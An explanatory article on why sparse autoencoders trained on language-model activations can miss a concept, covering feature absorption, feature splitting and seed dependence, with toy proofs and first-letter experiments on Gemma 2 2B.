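# Why a sparse autoencoder can lack a concept: feature absorption, feature splitting and dependence on the random seed

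## What does it mean to look for a concept in a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few components chosen from a very long list. Many of these components have a meaning people can recognise. In SAEs trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found one component for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for brain science (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024).

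Somebody who worries that a model deceives its users can search such a list for a component that represents deception. If they don't find one, the model may have no representation of deception, or it may have one that the list doesn't show because of how SAEs work.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the activation, which typically contains a few thousand numbers.

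A single entry of an activation seldom means much. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Directions do seem to carry meaning. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries, which can be present more or less strongly. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

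Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when its features correspond to directions in this way. A feature here is a property of the input that the model itself represents. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis that language models mostly work like this, but there are some apparent exceptions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, point to circular representations in Mistral and Llama that need more than one dimension.

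A space of 3,000 dimensions can have at most 3,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are almost at right angles, and a network can use those to store extra features. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones at oblique angles. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. The interference does little harm if features seldom occur together. Superposition also rules out some simple ways of making an inventory of features. Without it, one could find a feature's direction, remove it from the activations and go on to the next, but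 when directions overlap, each removal damages other features too.

### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $f(x)$, and its decoder turns that vector back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

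Each entry $f_i(x)$ belongs to one latent, the SAE's basic component. A latent fires, or is active, when its entry is above zero, and it then adds its decoder direction $d_i$ to the reconstruction. A latent therefore has two parts, a detector in the encoder and a direction in the decoder, and the two need not have the same meaning. The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width.

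Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the biases $b$ to lower a loss:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The squared term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. $S$ is a penalty on codes that use many latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note that for a given width and training method, a sparser code usually means a worse reconstruction.

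An SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of latents could rebuild the same activation. Training for sparsity favors combinations with few active latents. If the model's features really are sparse, such a combination is a reasonable guess at the right one, but still only a guess. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could rebuild everything perfectly by placing a latent at every possible activation, yet reveal no structure. The loss also includes no human labels, so a latent for deception will appear only if it helps to rebuild activations with few active latents.

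SAE designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. The older design uses ReLU for $\sigma$, which sets negative values to zero, and adds an L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations. The penalty drives weak activations to zero, but it also shrinks strong ones, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the activations tiny and the decoder directions long. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder directions or including that length in the penalty.

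A TopK SAE, the design that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adopted, drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the person training it chooses L0 directly. Every token gets the same number of active latents, regardless of how complex the token is.

JumpReLU, the function that Rajamanoharan and colleagues favour, gives each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. A latent's input tends to be high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias removes them but reduces the genuine values by the same amount, whereas JumpReLU removes them without changing the genuine values. The sparsity penalty is the number of active latents. This number changes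 in jumps and so provides no gradient for training, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an approximate gradient for values close to the threshold.

In all of these designs, an active latent either adds to the penalty or takes one of the $k$ places. This pressure toward sparsity makes the code readable, but it also causes some of the trouble with searching it.

Dictionaries have become very large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues reached 16 million latents on GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. But many latents in a large dictionary can go unused. In the 34-million one, roughly 65% never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. Gao and colleagues changed their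 training to try to prevent such dead latents, and reduced their share to 7% in their largest SAE.

### Matching a latent to a concept

To find out whether a latent matches a concept, a searcher needs labelled examples. The usual yardstick is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations to detect the concept. A probe finds a direction of its own, and the searcher can compare it with a latent's direction by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

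$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The other comparison uses the tokens on which the latent fires. Suppose a sample of 1,000 tokens contains 100 that begin with S, and a latent fires on 80 tokens, 72 of which begin with S. Its precision is the share of the tokens it fires on that begin with S, 72 out of 80, or 0.90. Its recall is the share of the tokens beginning with S that it fires on, 72 out of 100, or 0.72. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.80 here.

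Recall is easier to overlook than precision, because researchers often interpret a latent by reading examples of text on which it fires. Anyone who reads the 80 tokens in this example will see that nearly all of them begin with S and will call the latent "starts with S", without seeing the 28 S words on which it didn't fire.

### Features, latents and concepts

The literature often uses "feature" both for something in the model and for a component of the SAE, as Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues do. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two apart, which is essential when searching for a concept. A feature is part of the model, while a latent is part of one particular SAE and may or may not capture a feature. A concept comes from a person, who chooses a word such as "deception" and hopes that it matches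 both a feature in the model and a latent in the SAE. The target concept of a search is the word chosen for it.

Each of these can exist without the others. A model may track a statistical regularity that no language has a name for, or a person may name something that the model never represents as a single feature. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of a vision model that detects snouts, fur and eyes shortly before the layer in which it detects dog heads. A linear probe on the earlier layer will find a "dog detector", because these parts together predict dogs very well, even though the layer may have no dog feature. If it has none, an SAE without a dog latent there would not be missing one of the model's features. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available in the activation, but not that the model has a single feature for an SAE to find.

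Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on properties such as a text's sentiment and language, and scored each SAE by how well its best single latent did on each task. They concede that the test rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

Finding a latent does not establish what it represents, either. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet but warned against reading much into them, because a model can represent lying, or be able to lie, without lying to anyone. A latent that fires on novels about con men is in one sense a deception latent, but it is of little use for detecting when the model deceives its user.

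It is also uncertain whether a model has a definite set of features. Elhage and colleagues found "feature" hard to define and offered several working definitions without committing to one. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Saying that a model represents a concept that an SAE misses therefore assumes slightly more than anyone has established, though the assumption is safe for simple cases such as first letters.

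### The hope of a complete list

Much of the early interest in this work came from a larger goal than finding particular concepts. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model. A complete list would support claims about what a model does not contain, which ordinary testing cannot do because it only samples behaviour. Because a model that understands the world has to represent bad conduct, they saw that it would be a mistake to aim for the simplest such claim, that a model has no feature for deceptive behaviour. They suggested a subtler claim, that none of the deception features takes part in certain computations, which still requires knowing all the deception features.

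Olah restated the hope a year later. He wrote that, for safety, one would like to establish claims such as "a model will never lie", and that a complete set of features might make it possible to study all of a model's behaviour. He called the idea vague and highly speculative.

Leask and colleagues later argued that such a list would have to be unique, complete, and made of units that do not break down further, and that SAEs do not produce one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, came to a similar view and proposed treating a dictionary as a useful, but not necessarily exhaustive, way of dividing up activations. A search for one concept needs only a usable entry for that concept. The list does not have to be unique, and the other entries do not all have to be well formed.

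### Four ways to miss a concept

Sometimes an SAE has no latent for the concept. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller SAE had left out. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, since a latent that would hardly ever fire does little to lower the loss.

An SAE can also have a latent for a concept that doesn't fire on some examples of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B that appears to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly. A more specific latent for "short" carries the information instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It is easy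 to miss because someone who has found a convincing latent has no reason to keep looking.

In other cases, the concept is split across several latents. In another SAE for the same model, one latent fires on words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on words beginning with an uppercase "L". The two together detect the letter well, but either one alone detects it poorly. Such splitting tends to increase as dictionaries get wider, and it does little harm if the searcher looks for more than one latent.

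Finally, a concept may have a latent in one training run but not in another. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seeds shared about 30% of their latents. In the run without a matching latent, the concept may be missing altogether or split across several latents. Unlike the other cases, this one can't be detected from a single SAE.

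A concept may also be represented in the difference $x - \hat{x}$, the part of each activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. Engels and colleagues study this part under the name "dark matter".

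## Why does rewarding sparsity make general features stop firing?

The latent for words beginning with S in Gemma 2 2B doesn't fire on "short" because an SAE can encode that word more sparsely without it and reconstruct the activation just as well. An SAE can do the same whenever one feature always occurs with another, as a word always occurs with its first letter.

### Two codes for one word

Suppose the model has a feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". The first is the parent and the second is the child, because the child never occurs without the parent, while the parent often occurs without the child. The activation for "short" contains both directions. The activation for "sand" contains the parent direction but not the one for "short". Chanin and colleagues compare two ways for a pair of latents to encode such words:

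| Code | Latent | Encoder: fires on | Decoder: adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 1 | words starting with S | "starts with S" |
| Wanted | 2 | "short" | "short" |
| Absorbed | 1 | words starting with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| Absorbed | 2 | "short" | "short" + "starts with S" |

In the wanted code, both latents fire on "short" and the decoder adds their two directions. In the absorbed code, only the second latent fires on "short", but its decoder direction is the sum of those two directions. The first latent fires on "sand" in both codes. Both codes therefore rebuild every word perfectly, and their losses differ only in the sparsity term.

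The first latent has the same decoder direction in both codes. Someone who inspects it will see a clean direction for the letter S, with no sign that the encoder sometimes leaves the latent off when that feature is present.

The second latent is also easy to overlook in a search that ranks latents by their similarity to the probe for S. In the SAE for Gemma 2 2B, its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

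### What each code costs

Suppose the parent direction $p$ and the child direction $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. So 75% of inputs contain neither feature, 20% contain only the parent, and 5% contain both.

When both features are present, the absorbed code rebuilds $p + c$ with one latent. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$ and the decoder direction has length 1, so the latent fires with strength $\sqrt{2}$. The two separate latents would each fire with strength 1, for a total of 2.

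| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents: L1 | Absorbed: L1 | Separate latents: number active | Absorbed: number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 5% | 2 | 1.414 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.300 | 0.271 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The average L1 falls from $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$ to $0.20 + 0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.271$, and L0 falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The parent latent fires on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, so its recall is 80%, but its precision is still 100%.

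Merging lowers the sparsity penalty even when the parent and child have different strengths. If the parent has strength $a$ and the child strength $b$, separate latents add $a + b$ to the penalty, while the merged one adds $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, which is always less. With $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, the penalties are 6 and about 5.1, so merging removes about nine tenths of what the parent added.

More children make the gap larger. Suppose five children, each present on 5% of inputs and never two at once, together cover every case of the parent. Separate latents then give an average L1 of 0.50, and absorption reduces this to $0.25\sqrt{2} \approx 0.354$. L0 halves, from 0.50 to 0.25. Whenever the parent is present, a child latent supplies its direction, so the parent latent does not fire and its recall is zero. Training can leave it dead or use it for something else.

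A large enough dictionary could have no general latents for first letters. If an SAE had a latent for each word that starts with S, for example, it wouldn't need a general "starts with S" latent. The model would still represent the letter and a linear probe would still find it, but a search of the SAE's latents would not.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) therefore treats absorption as a form of feature splitting. Splitting replaces a "dog" latent with one latent for each breed. Absorption does the same but keeps an extra latent for dogs that belong to none of those breeds, which a person is likely to label "dog".

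### Does training find the cheaper code?

A cheaper code might exist without training ever reaching it. Chanin and colleagues address this with a proof and an experiment.

The proof describes a gradual path from the wanted code to the absorbed one. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent the child latent has absorbed:

| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
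| Child latent | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

When the parent occurs alone, the parent latent fires with strength 1 and the child latent is silent. When both occur, the negative weight on $c$ reduces the parent latent to $1 - \delta$, while the child latent fires with strength 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The total activation on these inputs is $2 - \delta$, so each step toward absorption lowers the penalty and leaves the reconstruction error at zero. Gradient descent can follow this slope all the way to $\delta = 1$, where the parent latent is silent.

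With the probabilities above, the average L1 in this proof falls from 0.30 to 0.25 instead of 0.271, because the proof omits the usual constraint on the length of decoder directions and the child's direction grows longer as $\delta$ rises. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the argument with decoder directions of length 1. In this example, the L1 when both features occur is then $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls continuously as $\delta$ rises, from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$.

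Both proofs consider only weights of a particular form, and training could move a real SAE's weights away from that form. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained a small SAE on artificial data. They placed four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, gave each a strength of 1, and built each input by adding up the active features. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained the SAE, which had four latents, on 100 million inputs with an L1 penalty.

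When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly, with one latent for each. The experimenters then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, keeping feature 1's frequency at 5% of inputs and changing nothing else. The latent for feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of both features' directions. The latents for features 2 and 3 remained perfect. The SAE had as many latents as there were features, and there was no superposition, so neither a shortage of latents nor interference between features can explain the result.

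### Why a hierarchy matters

Independent features are protected from absorption because latent activations can't be negative. Suppose training shifts a little of the parent direction into the child's decoder. Whenever the child latent fires, it adds slightly too much of the parent direction, and the parent latent has to fire slightly less to compensate. If the child sometimes occurs without the parent, the parent latent is already at zero on those inputs and can't go lower, so the reconstruction gets worse. In a hierarchy, the parent latent is always active when the child is, so its activation can be reduced to compensate.

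Dorrell turns this into a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet, assuming an L1 penalty, decoder directions of length 1 and an ideal encoder. For two latents with activations $z_p$ and $z_c$, whose decoder directions have an angle $\theta$ between them, part of the condition is

$$-\cos\theta \;\in\; \text{the range of } \frac{z_c - \bar z_c}{\bar z_c} \text{ on inputs where } z_p = 0,$$

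where $\bar z_c$ is the average activation of the child latent and its lowest activation is zero. In the wanted code, the child latent is always silent when the parent latent is. The fraction then has only one possible value, $-1$, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1 and the two directions must be identical. A separate parent and child are therefore unstable at any other angle. In the absorbed code with the numbers above, the child latent fires on 5% of inputs, all of them inputs on which the parent latent is silent. The range now runs from $-1$ to 19, which allows any angle.

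This result is stronger than the proof by Chanin and colleagues because, under Dorrell's assumptions, the wanted code is not even a local optimum where training could settle.

He also tested the condition on an SAE trained on OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used for training, he found no violations among about 14 million pairs drawn from 3,700 sufficiently active latents. Violations appeared when he applied the SAE to French and German Wikipedia or to computer code, and they usually involved one latent that fired only when another did. So someone who finds a latent for a special case of a concept shouldn't expect to also find a latent for the general concept that fires every time the first one does. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the theory leaves out the restrictions of a real encoder.

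More hopefully, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover all of a model's features if they are so sparse that almost every input has at most one active feature. The SAE must also have enough latents, and no two feature directions can have a positive overlap. A hierarchy breaks the sparsity condition however rare its features are, because the parent feature is active whenever the child is.

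Latents can also stop firing on their features without a strict hierarchy between those features. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to *A is for Absorption*, describes an SAE with eight latents trained on only four independent features. An ideal SAE would have used four latents and left the rest dead. This one used a spare latent for the combination of two features, and the latents for those two features didn't fire when both were present. The spare latent let the SAE encode the combination separately while still representing each feature when it occurred alone. Extra width can therefore reduce recall even for logically unrelated features.

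The right remedy for absorption depends on whether it is the best solution to the training problem or a point where training gets stuck before reaching a better one. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) treat it as the second in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their example, one latent responds to Border Collies and another to the three remaining breeds of dog. They argue that such a pattern can be a partial minimum, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. If this were the whole explanation, better optimisation would eliminate absorption.

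But the analysis by Tang and colleagues leaves out the reduction in sparsity penalty that causes absorption in the two-latent example. Their simplified loss has no sparsity penalty and counts only inputs with a single active feature, so the parent is only a label for a group of breeds, with no direction of its own. Training may well get stuck in the way they describe, but once the parent has its own direction and active latents are penalised, the absorbed code has the lower loss, so even a perfect optimiser would arrive at it.

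### When the parent latent fires weakly

In the examples so far, the parent and child always occur with the same relative strength. A merged latent suits this case, because it adds the two directions in a fixed ratio. Features in a language model probably vary more. Chanin and colleagues repeated their toy experiment with a parent whose strength changed slightly from one input to the next, and recorded these activations:

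| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent supplies most of the parent direction, and the parent latent supplies the rest. When the parent feature is weak enough, the child latent already supplies enough, so the parent latent does not fire. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It still lowers the sparsity penalty, because the two latents' activations in the second row add up to 1.49, while those of separate latents would add up to 2.

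When absorption is partial, measured recall depends on the activation threshold. A latent that fires at 0.22 is active at a threshold of zero, but a searcher who ignores weak activations as noise will count it as a miss. The activation's strength is also misleading, because in the second row the parent feature is fully present but the latent fires at less than a quarter of its usual value.

In real data, a child feature may also occur without its parent. For instance, a text about a con man usually involves deception, but it doesn't have to. In another version of the experiment, the child occurred without the parent in 5% of its occurrences. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 and the child latent at 1.05. When the child occurred alone, only the child latent fired, at 0.95.

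Inputs on which the child feature occurs without its parent weakened absorption but did not remove it. A child latent that fully included the parent direction would wrongly add that direction to all of these inputs, which would increase the squared error. The SAE therefore merged only part of the parent direction into the child latent. A few exceptions to a hierarchy are not enough to prevent the general latent from being partly absorbed.

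### Using the same weights for encoder and decoder

Full absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ. The parent latent's encoder has a negative weight on the child, which its decoder lacks, and the child latent's decoder contains the parent direction, which its encoder lacks. Early SAEs for language models often had tied weights, so the encoder and decoder shared one set of directions. *Broken Latents* reports that a tied SAE recovers all the true features in the four-feature hierarchy.

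Tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B nevertheless showed signs of absorption or something similar, and *Broken Latents* examines whether having too few latents could be the cause. The toy SAE had one latent per feature, but a language model may have far more features than its SAE has latents. In a new experiment, a tied SAE encoded 20 features with 5 latents. When the features were independent, it represented the five that contributed most to the squared error and did not represent the others. When one of the unrepresented features was made the parent of two of the five, the latents for those two each took on part of the parent's direction and a negative component of the other child's direction.

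The extreme case is an SAE with a single latent. One might expect it to learn the parent and ignore the children, for which it has no room. In the experiment, each of two children was present on 40% of the inputs that contained the parent. The latent learned a mixture of all three, whether or not the weights were tied. The squared error explains why. When the parent is present, the average activation from these three features is

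$$p + 0.4\,c_1 + 0.4\,c_2,$$

so a direction that includes some of each child rebuilds the inputs better on average than $p$ does.

Dorrell's theory predicts the same thing. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are at right angles. A narrow dictionary can therefore have a general latent that fires on all the right cases but points in a slightly wrong direction. Using that direction to change the model's behaviour will also change its representation of more specific concepts, such as labradors.

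### Why TopK does not remove the incentive

A TopK SAE gains from using one latent instead of two, but not from lowering the total activation from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, because it has no penalty on activations. With $k$ fixed, a latent that doesn't have to fire for the parent leaves a place for another feature, which improves the reconstruction. A penalty on the number of active latents, as in the JumpReLU SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, has a similar effect, since absorption lowers that number from 0.30 to 0.25 in the example above.

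Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. Their data had 12 features. Ten were independent, each present on 15% of inputs. The other two were a parent, present on 40% of inputs, and its child, present on 60% of those. The SAE could use two latents per input on average, and it learned a clear absorption pattern.

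An average input contained $10 \times 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14$ features, slightly more than the number of latents the SAE could activate. With absorption, the child latent also represented the parent feature, so the parent latent didn't have to fire alongside it. This reduced the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which was within the limit.

TopK changes the incentive in one respect. With L1, each small step toward absorption lowers the penalty. The argument of Jin and colleagues implies that under TopK, a parent latent that fires weakly still uses one of the k slots, and it frees that slot only by not firing at all.

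Jin and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that both methods measure sparsity one input at a time. Neither method rewards an SAE for encoding a feature with the same latent on every input, so the SAE can use one latent for the S in "sand" and another for the S in "short" without being penalized. Their remedy is a training objective that compares inputs across a batch.

### The opposite use of the word

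Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, offer a formula for the amount of sparsity pressure at which absorption begins. Their model is a family of features such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as the children. The family has a shared direction $v$ of length 1, and each child has the direction

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the part peculiar to that child and $\alpha$ is its size. The peculiar parts have length 1 and are at right angles to $v$ and to one another. Each child is present or absent independently, and an input with a set $S$ of $k$ children is the sum

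$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i.$$

The loss is the squared error plus a charge of $\lambda$ for each active latent. Zhang and colleagues compare two dictionaries:

- One has a latent for each child. It rebuilds the input exactly with $k$ active latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$.
- The other has a single latent for the shared direction. It uses one active latent but loses all the peculiar parts, at a cost of $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$.

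The second is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two children present and 0.375 with three, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of children grows. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome above the threshold "parent absorption".

*HiPACE* uses "absorption" in nearly the reverse of Chanin and colleagues' sense. For Chanin and colleagues, the general latent stops firing because specific latents carry its direction, whereas in *HiPACE* the specific latents disappear and only the general direction remains. The dictionary that Zhang and colleagues count as free of absorption has no latent for fruit, and the latent for each specific fruit includes the fruit direction. By Chanin and colleagues' definition, this is the extreme case of absorption, in which the specific latents cover every case of the general concept.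 Someone searching that dictionary would find a latent for "pear" but not for "fruit", and the opposite is true of the dictionary that Zhang and colleagues call absorbed.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their notion differs from that of Chanin and colleagues. But they describe Chanin and colleagues' notion as a child latent that fails to fire in some cases, when in that work the parent latent is the one that fails to fire.

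The two theories don't contradict each other, because they apply to different situations. The formula in *HiPACE* requires at least two children to be present at once. With only one, using the child's latent gives a loss of $\lambda$ and using the shared latent gives $\lambda + \alpha^2$, so the child's latent is better at any sparsity pressure. This is the case for first letters, since a token can't be two words at once. A single latent for the shared direction gives a lower loss only when several children are present in the same activation.

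The threshold also depends on the simplifying assumptions that all the children have the same strength and that the parent never occurs without a child. It comes from comparing only the two pure dictionaries. Zhang and colleagues also considered a mixed dictionary, with the shared direction and some of the peculiar parts, and found no value of $\lambda$ at which it beats both pure ones.

The evidence supports the formula better in artificial data than in a language model. The predicted threshold was within about 5% of the observed one in 30 artificial settings, but this check applied the same two loss formulas to random inputs, so agreement was expected. SAEs trained with TopK came within one step of the predicted $k$ in 12 of 16 settings.

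Zhang and colleagues preregistered the prediction that in Pythia-160m, a small open language model, families with higher estimated thresholds would show less absorption, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41. They attributed this to the effect of family size on their measure and designed a new one, which compares how well the decoder directions match the parent and the children. They then applied the new measure, without further changes, to families they hadn't used before, and found correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. This suggests that the theory ranks families in roughly the right order. It doesn't test the threshold itself, because the SAEs for Pythia use TopK and so have no $\lambda$ to compare with the threshold.

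## How common is absorption in real language models?

In toy experiments, researchers can check for absorption directly because they chose the features. In a language model, they first have to know when a general latent should have fired. Chanin and colleagues therefore studied first letters, for which correct labels are easy to get and indisputable. The hierarchy is also strict, since "short" begins with S in every text. And Gemma 2 2B can reliably name a token's first letter, even for long tokens.

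### First letters as a test case

The experiments used tokens containing only English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt gave a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues took the activation at the token "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and used the other 20% to test the probes and the SAEs.

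Chanin and colleagues mostly used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. They chose SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, trained on the residual stream, the running activation to which each layer adds its output. They also trained their own SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and trained TopK SAEs for Llama as well.

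For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. One or two latents usually stood out clearly, and a different selection method gave nearly identical results. In every SAE, these latents classified first letters worse than the probes did.

The latents' errors depended on the SAE's L0. At a low L0, they had high precision and low recall, so they seldom fired on a wrong letter but missed many right ones. At a high L0, they had low precision and high recall. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0.

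The sparsest SAEs are therefore the most likely to mislead someone who interprets latents by reading the text on which they fire.

### What happens when the latent for "short" is removed

Low recall doesn't prove absorption, because a latent could also miss a word if its threshold is too high or if the SAE has failed to capture the letter in that word at all. Chanin and colleagues examined one miss closely to find out where the information about the letter had gone.

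That miss was on the word "short", where the main latent for S, number 6510, doesn't fire. The SAE has 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, and takes its input from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 1085 fires instead. It also responds to variants such as "SHORT", and it supplies about as much of the S direction as the main latent normally would.

This shows that latent 1085 could have told the model the first letter, but not that the model used it. To test that, Chanin and colleagues ablated each latent: they set its activation to zero, let the model finish its computation and measured the change in its answer. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that only the missing latent could make a difference. Their measure of the answer was

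$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l],$$

where $g$ is the score (the logit) that the model gives to each possible next token, $y$ is the correct letter and the sum runs over the 25 wrong ones.

Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Chanin and colleagues then removed the S probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, and this time it had no significant effect. So the model was getting the letter from the small part of latent 1085 that points along the S direction, not from whatever else the latent represents about the word.

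In another experiment, they tried to change the letter that the model named. They set the main latent for a word's true first letter to zero and turned on the main latent for another letter at its usual strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but it worked completely for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because turning off the general latent does nothing for a word on which it was already inactive.

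### Counting the absorbed words

To find out how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. They begin with a probe that may use only the single best latent, then allow it two, three and so on. A further latent counts as a main latent if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This way, a letter with one latent for lowercase and another for uppercase counts as split, not absorbed.
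2. Collect the words that the full linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fire. If a letter has more than 200 such words, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on each of these words.
4. Call a word absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

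The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words beginning with S, the main latent misses 150 of them, and 60 of those pass the fourth step. The absorption rate is then 6%, although the latent misses 15% of the words. The other 90 misses have a different cause or a less clear one.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at examples, but report that the exact values matter little. For example, any threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 works for the increase in F1, and any from 0.5 to 3.0 works for the lead in ablation effect.

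Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including the L1 and TopK SAEs for the smaller models. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Both trends fit the idea that absorption saves active latents, since a wider SAE has more room for latents that represent single words, and a sparser one gains more from using one latent in place of two. The rate showed no obvious pattern across layers, but it varied widely between letters. The average over the alphabet is therefore a poor guide to the rate for any one letter, and likewise for a single concept that someone is searching for.

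Chanin and colleagues think their rate is probably too low. It leaves out partial absorption, because it excludes any word on which a main latent fires, even weakly. It also leaves out words for which several latents absorb the feature together, because none of them has a large enough lead over the others.

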